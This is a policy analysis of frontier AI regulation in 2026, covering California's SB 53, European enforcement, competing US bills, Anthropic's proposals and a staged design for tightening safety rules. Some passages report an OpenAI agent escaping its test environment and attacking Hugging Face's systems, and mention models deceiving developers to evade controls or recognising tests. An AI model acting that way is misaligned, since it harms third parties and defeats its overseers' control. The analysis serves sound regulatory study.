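In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not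 do.

The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had published its framework, so the law's transparency requirements have some value even without a penalty. But the dispute was about what OpenAI had promised. A clearer promise would have settled it but would not have shown whether the model was safe. Only the state's Attorney General can take such a case to court.

The public doesn't yet know how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised totals until January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

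Even then, the totals may leave out many informative cases. The Next Web reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under SB 53, such an escape is a critical safety incident if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm as the law defines it, or if the model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone may meet none of these conditions. The European code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits such an attack much better.

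This is a serious weakness in a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that acting too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law lets developers design their own controls and gives the government ways to check their claims. The paper calls it a critical first step, but says California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for more capacity to evaluate models and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. Some people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports.

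California could close the gap by requiring developers to report near misses, as offshore regulators do for gas leaks. It could then use the reports to see whether a developer's controls were improving.

### The first months of European enforcement

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face. By then, the Union had postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It did not postpone enforcement against developers of frontier models.

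The change was less abrupt than the date suggests, because the AI Office had already been holding technical discussions with developers for a year. The European Commission called these discussions "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and said they would continue and perhaps intensify. According to Lawfare's analysis, the Office's choices in the first months would affect whether developers took the code seriously or treated it as a voluntary gesture.

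It makes sense to begin with discussions, because the Office has little experience of judging risk tiers and developers may share more when they don't expect a fine. British offshore inspectors also settle most breaches informally. But those inspectors work from a safety case they have already accepted, and the offshore division had about 125 staff in 2015, while The Next Web put the European enforcement unit at 36 people. The discussions are also confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Office has asked a developer to strengthen its safeguards, or whether the developer agreed.

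## US proposals of 2026 and the dispute over when to bind

The state laws and the European code mostly let developers decide how safe their own models must be. In 2026, members of Congress proposed three bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous model, and Anthropic and the White House proposed their own plans. The proposals differ on how much lawmakers need to know before setting binding safety standards, and on who should bear the risk in the meantime.

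### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad principles and add specific rules over time. They recommended that lawmakers require developers to follow high-level safety principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulator's capacity. A law on the power-grid hazard might first require developers to keep the risk of an AI-assisted attack acceptably low. A few years later, after seeing which tests and safeguards worked, the regulator could require developers to run a particular simulated attack as a test and meet a minimum success rate for safeguards.

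These recommendations rest on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if people contest them.

| Assumption | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Yes for loss of control, much less for hacking |
| Many safety practices are still new | Largely |
| Developers are best placed to improve those practices | Mostly, though outsiders build some of the hardest tests |
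| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Yes |
| Regulators have limited expertise and access | Yes in the United States, less so in Britain |
| Regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful |
| Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | Yes for the largest |

A review of developers' published policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), supports the assumptions about new practices and incentives. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and they tended to promise future safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which could let standards slip across the whole industry. If two rivals took turns releasing models, and each accepted 10% more risk than the other's latest model,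 the accepted risk after ten releases would be 2.6 times its starting level.

The first assumption now holds better for some risks than for others. AISI can watch a model break into a simulated network, so a regulator could already write a specific test for hacking. For loss of control, a detailed rule might lock in a test that models recognise as a test. Regulators should therefore move from principles to rules at different times for different risks, which fits Schuett and colleagues' view that the right level of detail varies between requirements.

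Schuett and colleagues' sixth assumption is the weakest. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold it had written itself, and New Zealand's building inspectors could not judge new wall designs without criteria. Assessing a company's practices may take as much expertise as writing a rule. If so, a law based on principles needs a capable regulator on the day it takes effect, but Schuett and colleagues expected governments to still be building one.

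In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment proposed a middle course between detailed regulation and waiting for risk management to mature. Policymakers would encourage developers to improve their methods quickly and revise them continually. Critics would focus less on the lack of rigour in early frameworks and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions they list. A regulator could check both with little effort. But a company can also weaken its framework by revising it, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its promise to pause training.

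### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic has also argued for introducing obligations in stages, and its position has moved through those stages faster than any legislature has. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why the company at first supported only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. Transparency would produce evidence that lawmakers could use to write targeted rules.

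By June, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding flaws in software. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He added that future systems might need stricter controls, closer to those on nuclear materials.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal published with the essay, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. The spending test would cover well-funded new companies with powerful models but few customers, which the state laws largely miss. An independent evaluator would review each developer's tests and risk reports, and the government could block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic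 harm. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic suggested policymakers could start with a lighter approach and adapt it as evaluation matured, but the summary includes no test for when evaluation is mature enough.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

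The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh (2026), a technology commentator. If a company's models help it build a successor every three months, a 75-day wait would cut the pace from four generations a year to about two, unless older models did much of the work during the wait. An inspector could easily count the days but would find it harder to decide which models are "much stronger", and a developer could avoid the wait by releasing several small improvements instead of one large one.

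Anthropic's sequence looks like a system in which obligations follow the evidence, but the evidence that changed the company's mind came from its own model, not from the transparency laws, which had yet to produce any public totals of incidents. Another developer might have said less about a similar model. Amodei also worried that the actions governments were starting to take were at least a year behind the technology. Unless a law specifies what triggers the second stage, someone has to notice the danger and then persuade a legislature to act.

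### Is it safer to wait?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating is itself risky. Some dangers are much harder to study than others, so a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect the harder ones. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues value evidence, so they think the first aim of AI law should be to produce it.

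A simple comparison shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that a rule would cost developers $C$ over the next 18 months, and that without it there is a chance $p$ of an attack that the rule would have prevented, causing damage $H$. Ignoring everything else, lawmakers should act now if

$$p \times H > C$$

If the rule costs $150 million and the attack would cause $10 billion in damage, adopting the rule is justified when the probability $p$ is above 1.5%. Current methods cannot reliably distinguish a probability of 0.5% from one of 5%, so the decision depends on judgement about how to act without good evidence.

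The comparison also leaves out two effects. An early rule may generate evidence, as Casper and colleagues would want, which favors acting now. But it may also address the wrong danger and be hard to repeal, which was Amodei's concern in 2023 and 2024. Older regulations support both sides. The EPA tried to settle how much risk was acceptable before acting on toxic air pollutants, and regulated only seven in twenty years. The Delaney Clause bound food companies before anyone could estimate small cancer risks, and eventually banned traces that were almost harmless.

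Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by paying for measurement before they need it. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, one such bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked the government in July to support the development of tools for pacing automated AI research. The bill would not limit research, but any later limit on its pace would need this kind of measurement.

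### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June. They introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. In November, Trahan released an updated version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft soon followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses.

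*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The entries in its last column depend on who has to act before a model can be released or stopped.

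| Proposal | Who tests | What stops a model | If tests are inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verifiers | A government order | The developer can release it unless the government acts |
| SAFE | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet federal standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary has to judge whether the danger is acceptable |
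| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | Lack of approval | The model waits until the regulator approves it |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The developer can release it |

Suppose evaluators estimate that a model's yearly chance of contributing to a major blackout is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. That uncertainty would delay the model's release under MONITOR, but under FRONTIER it would do so only if an official chose to act on it. Because tests of frontier AI are so often inconclusive, this difference may matter more than the exact wording of the safety standard.

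FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, licensed verifiers would assess whether each of the largest developers had an adequate safety framework. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praised that version for keeping technical standards out of the statute, so that practice could change without a new law. Verifiers could demand more as tests improved, but they could also relax their demands, for example to attract developers as clients.

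The July version had stronger penalties than the state laws. Its maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation in California.

SAFE would have government evaluators test models inside companies, both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. Liability does not require anyone to estimate a risk in advance, so it would suit cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where the harm was limited and the victim was known. It would deter catastrophes less well, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth.

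SAFE is also the only one of the three to address the pace of AI research directly. Under it, CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. Limits on capability growth would depend on measures as immature as METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Computing power is much easier to measure, but a limit on it would have the same gap as the state laws' computation thresholds. CAISI could also require companies to keep people meaningfully involved, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

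### Powers to tighten, but few triggers

None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe is a true ratchet, because none would force federal standards to tighten. Rep. Sara Jacobs said in a press release that SAFE was "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but a regulator that can adapt a standard can also relax it unless the law prevents this. MONITOR would let the regulator ask for more each time a developer sought approval, but it would also let a later administration ask for less.

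SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. Over the 18 months, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow about fivefold at the slower of AISI's two estimated growth rates, or about fourteenfold at the faster.

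The government would need some of those 18 months to hire evaluators and write standards. It might still not be ready in time, just as EPA finished its main limits on toxic air pollutants about four years late. The emergency power would offer some protection during a delay. But Jacobs described it as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", so it would not help much with a danger that grows gradually over several releases.

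Delay would have had a worse effect under the July version of FRONTIER. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) warned that the market for private verifiers would take years to set up, while the bill would override state laws immediately and permanently. A slow regulator would have left developers with fewer enforceable duties than before. ARI also objected that developers could decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweighed the dangers. The revised bill largely answers both objections, because it leaves stronger state laws in place and lets the government block a model. Under MONITOR, a slow regulator would hold up releases, so developers would have a strong reason to want it well funded, but also a reason to press for quick approvals.

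### Anthropic's draft and "imminent" risk

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

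The numbers match those in the state laws, but those laws define a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" rather than "imminent". If a model could guide someone through a two-year project to build a dangerous virus, the risk might justify blocking the release, yet a court could reasonably find that it was not imminent. By the time an attack was close, thousands of people might have used the model, and if the developer had published the weights, nobody could withdraw them.

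Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. That period would not begin while an assessment dragged on, or if it ended without a clear answer.

In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood. Hashim argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation. A few days earlier, an Anthropic spokesperson had told Politico that the bill represented the company's June proposals and contained "sensible policies". However, the June proposal referred to a "significant" risk of catastrophic harm, which covers far more cases than an imminent risk.

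A narrow power is harder to abuse. An official who can block any model that seems dangerous could also use that power against a company the administration dislikes, and Amodei's June essay called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But a law could limit that danger by requiring published reasons and quick court review, without making officials wait until a catastrophe is close.

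### The White House accord

The executive branch has been reviewing models without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department in June which "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had used in a decision on frontier AI exports. In August, five Democratic senators called the administration's oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). In their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked which agencies made the decisions, under what legal authority, and whether independent experts could take part.

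Amodei reports in his November essay that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated steps similar to embedding outside evaluators in companies. The SI Force, a White House body, then gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is about a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect, and long before SAFE's main duties could.

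The accord's main advantage is speed. However, a developer can meet a deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, whatever the auditor later finds, and even if the audit reaches no clear conclusion. A future president could also abandon the accord without a vote in Congress. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect put the administration's current approach into law, which would at least make it harder to abandon.

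### Capture

Critics use "capture" for two different worries. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies can use regulation to burden smaller rivals.

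Sacks's objection is weaker where the duties apply only to the largest companies. The July version of FRONTIER required independent verification only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending, which would cover roughly five companies. But a pace limit could protect whichever company was ahead when the limit began, because rivals would have less chance to catch up.

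Karpf's objection is especially strong against private testers. The sponsors of the June draft argued in an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) that private verifiers would be more agile than a federal regulator. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argued that funding CAISI to run the tests would not be enough "because the tests don't exist yet". That is a good reason to pay several organisations to invent tests, but a much weaker reason to let their verdicts decide whether a model is safe.

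The July bill would also have given licensed verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, according to PolicyRisk (2026). It would have exempted their reports to the government from freedom of information requests. Immunity would avoid the problem New Zealand's private building certifiers faced when insurers stopped covering them. But unless the regulator checks its work, a verifier has little reason to be strict when developers pay it, victims cannot sue it and the public cannot read its reports. SAFE's government evaluators would not depend on developers for income, though developers could still hire them away.

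### Cost and state law

The usual argument for overriding state rules is that complying with many different laws is costly. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal framework with mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that a federal law would help only if it replaced state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

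The three state laws differ little so far. They share their main definitions, and a developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one. Compliance would cost more if states began to require conflicting tests. A federal law could prevent this by making states accept the same test results, while still letting them require safer results.

Opposition to overriding state law comes from both parties. Republican Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call (2026) quoted Brad Carson of ARI, who said the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it too weak to justify overriding the states. Anthropic took a similar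 position in June, saying that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Anthropic's leaked draft would nevertheless have overridden some state laws. The company told The Next Web that this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so states could keep tightening their own rules if a federal regulator stalled. California's car standards helped tighten national limits in this way for decades. But states may not do the same for AI. CSIS found that modest state AI bills that mirrored what companies already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

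## What the cases share, and a tightening obligation built from them

The table compares the six older regimes. Drinking water and food additives have separate rows because their rules worked so differently.

| Regime | What regulators could measure | First form of rule | What triggered change | If nobody acted | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Exhaust per mile in a laboratory | Technology-forcing limit | Deadlines in the statute, later road tests | The limit took effect | Tighter, after delays; greenhouse gas limits repealed |
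| Toxic air pollutants | Most emissions, but cancer risk only roughly | Broad health duty, replaced in 1990 by best-performer limits | Twenty years of deadlock | Case-by-case limits in the first stage, nothing later | Much tighter once, then mostly flat |
| Drinking water | Most chemicals, but not rare parasites in tap water | Numerical limit or required treatment | Outbreaks, new laws and better instruments | The old limit stayed | Tighter; some PFAS limits now at risk |
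| Food additives | Traces, but not the risk from them | Ban on any carcinogen | Better detection | The ban widened by itself | Tighter, until Congress exempted pesticides |
| Nuclear power | Failures of parts, but not meltdowns | Prescriptive design rules | Accidents and operating data | The old rules stayed | Both ways |
| Offshore oil (UK) | Leaks, but not platform disasters | Prescriptive rules, then safety cases | Piper Alpha | No accepted safety case, no operation | Much tighter once, then mostly flat |
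| Building code (New Zealand) | Visible features of a wall, but not leaks until years later | Prescriptive rules, then broad goals | Complaints about cost, then rotting homes | Untested methods stayed in use | Looser, tighter, now partly looser |

Numerical limits worked best where inspectors could measure the regulated quantity directly, as with car exhaust and most chemicals in water. EPA's original duty on toxic air pollutants and New Zealand's rule on damp walls set goals that nobody could check, and both worked poorly until legislators added requirements inspectors could verify. But good measurement did not guarantee a strict rule, since California dropped its early quotas for electric cars even though the cars were easy to count.

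None of the regimes began with an enforceable limit on the yearly chance of a disaster. Such numbers came later, mostly as guides for judging engineers' calculations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that, for British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead.

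Scheduled reviews led to less change than accidents, lawsuits and new statutes did. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 American initiatives to revisit old rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Only five initiatives both gathered new evidence and used it to reconsider a rule. In all five, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who could change the rule, and the pressure for reviews had come from outside the agency.

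The best developed of the five covers national air quality standards, which Congress told EPA to review every five years. EPA often ran late, and it began several reviews only after someone sued. The reviews relaxed some standards and tightened others. They also let EPA replace a poor measure of particle pollution. EPA first limited all airborne particles, then those under 10 micrometres across, and then those under 2.5, as research linked the smallest particles to the most harm. Congress had paid for much more of that research than EPA requested.

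### Four stages for attacks on power grids

The following design illustrates the obligation for one risk, that someone uses a frontier model to cause a major blackout, and its numbers are examples. Hacking is a suitable starting point because its risk measurements are the most mature, but the same stages could apply to other risks on slower timetables.

| Stage | What the developer must do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
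|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure and minimum safeguards | Publish a safety framework, report incidents and near misses, and apply a short list of prescribed safeguards | Two independent laboratories test the same models and get closely matching results |
| 2. Standard tests | Let outsiders test each major model before release or wide internal use | The tests rank developers' safeguards consistently, and better scores go with fewer successful attacks in realistic exercises |
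| 3. Best-performer floor | Match a minimum derived from the best safeguards in the industry | Independent risk models roughly agree, and their forecasts of common events hold up for two years |
| 4. Quantitative limit | Keep the upper bound on the yearly chance of a blackout below 1 in 10,000 | – |

Each stage adds to the duties before it. A developer at stage 4 would still report near misses, because the risk model needs them.

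Stage 1 resembles the American state laws, but it also covers near misses and requires a few specific safeguards, such as monitoring accounts for attacks on grid control software. The safeguards matter because process duties alone can produce what *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) calls "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the right documents and committees but changes little else. A developer could replace a prescribed safeguard with another that stops at least as many test attacks, much as factories can under the Clean Air Act.

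It also makes sense to start collecting data soon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that attacks carried out without frontier AI are getting harder to find. Without records of them, nobody will have a baseline for estimating how much risk AI adds.

At stage 2 the tests have no pass mark, so a flawed test does limited damage while researchers improve it. "Closely matching" could mean success rates within ten percentage points. If a model succeeds about half the time, each laboratory would need roughly 190 runs to keep chance differences within that margin 95% of the time. AISI reported a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest range, so at that rate each laboratory would spend about $32,000.

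The exercises at the end of stage 2 would test whether scores predict how well safeguards work outside the laboratory. For example, hired attackers could try to use each developer's public model against a replica of a power company's network while staff defend it. If the safeguards that scored best on the standard test did no better than the others in the exercise, the area would stay at stage 2 and the testers would need a new test.

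### Who decides

The regulator should not judge alone whether the evidence is good enough, because the decision affects its workload and political standing. The design therefore has an independent measurement panel make that technical finding and leaves the decision on rules to the regulator.

American air safety works this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after a controversy over cargo doors that had failed in flight. According to a congressional report cited by McCray and colleagues, the board had made more than 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities had carried out over 80% of them.

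*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who should be able to stop frontier AI development, proposes that supervisors serve fixed terms and declare their interests, and that their staff observe a cooling-off period before working for a laboratory. The panel would need all three rules, and would also assign testers to developers at random so that a tester could not win business by being lenient. Jackson and colleagues add that no organisation should both advise a developer on a risk model and audit it.

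### Why a best-performer floor fails with five developers

Stage 3 borrows from the limits on toxic air pollutants, but their formula would not work in such a small industry. In small categories, the U.S. Code (2014) bases the minimum on the average of the best five plants, which includes the worst plant if there are only five.

Suppose testers run the same simulated grid attacks against five developers' safeguards, which let through 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15% of them. The average is 6%, six times the best result, and three developers already meet it.

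EPA's usual allowance for variation would make the limit weaker still. With one result per developer, a variance of 32.5 and compliance tests that average three runs, the upper prediction limit is

$$6 + 3.75\sqrt{32.5\left(\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{3}\right)} \approx 22\%$$

Every developer passes, including the worst. The multiplier of 3.75 is so high because five results provide little information about how much future results will vary.

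EPA has faced a similar case. *Approach for Applying the Upper Prediction Limit to Limited Datasets* (Parker and Shrager, 2014), an EPA staff memo, describes a category with only two furnaces making ferromanganese, an alloy used in steel. EPA set the floor using both furnaces, and the limit for one group of pollutants came out at about twice the furnaces' average emissions. The staff considered this reasonable, but noted that EPA could use 95% or 90% confidence instead of 99% when a small dataset gave an unreasonable limit. At 95%, the limit for the five AI developers would fall from 22% to about 15%, which is still no stricter than the worst developer's result.

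In a small industry, each company also has too much influence over the floor. A developer whose result counts for a fifth of the average can loosen everyone's limit by doing worse, and a leader that improves tightens its own obligation.

One replacement is to base the floor on the single best performer, as the Clean Air Act does for new plants, with an allowance for luck and a year for others to catch up. If the best safeguards let through 5 of 500 attacks, the measured rate is 1%, and the floor would be the 95% upper bound, about 2.1%. Two of the five developers would already comply. With 5,000 attacks and the same measured rate, the floor would be about 1.3%. More testing therefore tightens the rule, as it did for European diesel cars.

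Another option is to combine the best practices of different companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%.

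The combined list suits practices such as giving one executive responsibility for risk, which a company can copy without new research. It suits technical safeguards less well, because they may interfere with each other. The scores also measure what companies promised in writing, rather than what they did or how well it worked. A sensible law would use the best tested result for safeguards and the combined list for governance.

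Leading developers would still need a reason to improve. The Clean Air Act gave plants six years under an alternative limit if they cut their emissions by 90% before EPA proposed a standard. Six years is far too long for AI, but a developer that sets the floor could get faster reviews or pay lower fees.

### The upper-bound rule

At stage 4 the developer has to show that the yearly risk is below a number. Let $\hat p$ be the best estimate, $F$ the factor by which the true risk could plausibly exceed it, and $L$ the limit. The rule is

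$$\hat p \times F \le L$$

The law would have to define "plausibly", for example as 95% confidence. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Best estimate per year | Uncertainty | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 | Thirtyfold | 6 in 10,000 | Fails |
| 2 in 100,000 | Threefold | 6 in 100,000 | Passes |
| 3 in a million | Thirtyfold | 9 in 100,000 | Passes |

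The first two developers have the same estimated risk, but only the one with better measurements may release its model. The other can make its model much safer or measure the risk more precisely. If its estimate stays at 2 in 100,000, it has to reduce the uncertainty to fivefold. Better measurement can therefore help a developer qualify for release, whereas a limit on the best estimate would give no credit for it.

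The drawback is that the rule will block some safe models. If the true risk is 2 in 100,000, keeping the first developer's model off the market prevents little harm. That may be acceptable when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but the rule would be a poor one for ordinary product defects.

Developers could not earn all of the relief by themselves. As in the earlier example of losses at power companies, much of the uncertainty would remain even after perfect tests, because estimates of the number of attempts and the damage would still span wide ranges. Governments and power companies hold records that could narrow those ranges, so stage 4 would be unfair, and probably unworkable, unless they shared those records.

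The law should also define precisely what the limit covers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that a threshold becomes more specific, and easier to quantify, as drafters combine more elements. For the grid, these might include how many people lose power, for how long, and how much the model must have contributed. The law should specify whether the limit applies to each developer or to the whole industry, because five developers, each adding a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, could together add about 1 in 2,000.

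### When an upper bound is too low

An upper bound is useful only if the risk model includes most of the ways an attack could happen. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only a small selection of scenarios. Such estimates are adequate for comparing two safeguards but not for showing that a model is safe.

The regulator can crudely correct for routes the risk model missed. Suppose hired attackers find ten working routes to a blackout, and the model had included seven of them. If the missing routes are about as dangerous as the others, the regulator can multiply the upper bound by 10/7. The passing developer's bound rises from 6 in 100,000 to about 9 in 100,000, which still passes. If the model had included only five of the ten, the bound would be 12 in 100,000 and the developer would fail.

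Treating risk factors as independent can also make the bound too low. A risk model with five uncertain factors has ten pairs that might move together, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current risk models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it. The law could require developers to assume that such factors rise together unless they have evidence otherwise.

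*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the deeper problem that people may not be able to imagine all the relevant events, let alone assign them probabilities. If so, hired attackers would miss some routes too. For loss of control, where this worry is strongest, stage 4 may never be justified. The design allows for that, because no area has to reach stage 4 by a fixed date.

### Basel's penalty for poor forecasts

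The upper-bound rule gives developers a reason to claim more certainty than they have. Banks had the same incentive in the 1990s, when supervisors began letting them use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a set of rules from an international group of bank supervisors, made a bank hold more capital if its forecasts proved too optimistic.

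Each day the bank estimates a loss that its actual losses should exceed on only 1% of days. Every quarter it counts how often its losses exceeded the estimate over the past 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 such exceptions on average. The supervisor multiplies the bank's risk estimate by a factor that depends on the count.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
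| 0–4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

The committee used three zones because no single cut-off worked. With a cut-off at five exceptions, an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of failing, while a model that covers only 97% of days, instead of 99%, has a 12.8% chance of staying in the green zone. In the yellow zone, the multiplier normally rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, it rises almost automatically, because an accurate model would land there only about 3 times in 10,000.

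The penalty roughly corrects the error. With five exceptions in 250 days, the model appears to cover 98% of days. If losses follow a bell curve, its estimates would have to be about 14% higher to cover 99%. Raising the basic multiplier of 3 by 14% adds about 0.4, which is the penalty for five exceptions.

Nobody can check forecasts of AI-assisted blackouts in this way, but developers could forecast related outcomes that they can observe often, such as the share of new test attacks that get past a safeguard, the next model's score on a cyber range, or the number of accounts caught probing power companies. If a developer made 50 independent forecasts a year, each with a 95% upper bound, it should also miss 2.5 on average. The Basel zones would then work almost unchanged, since an accurate forecaster would have about a 10% chance of five or more misses and a 0.02% chance of ten or more.

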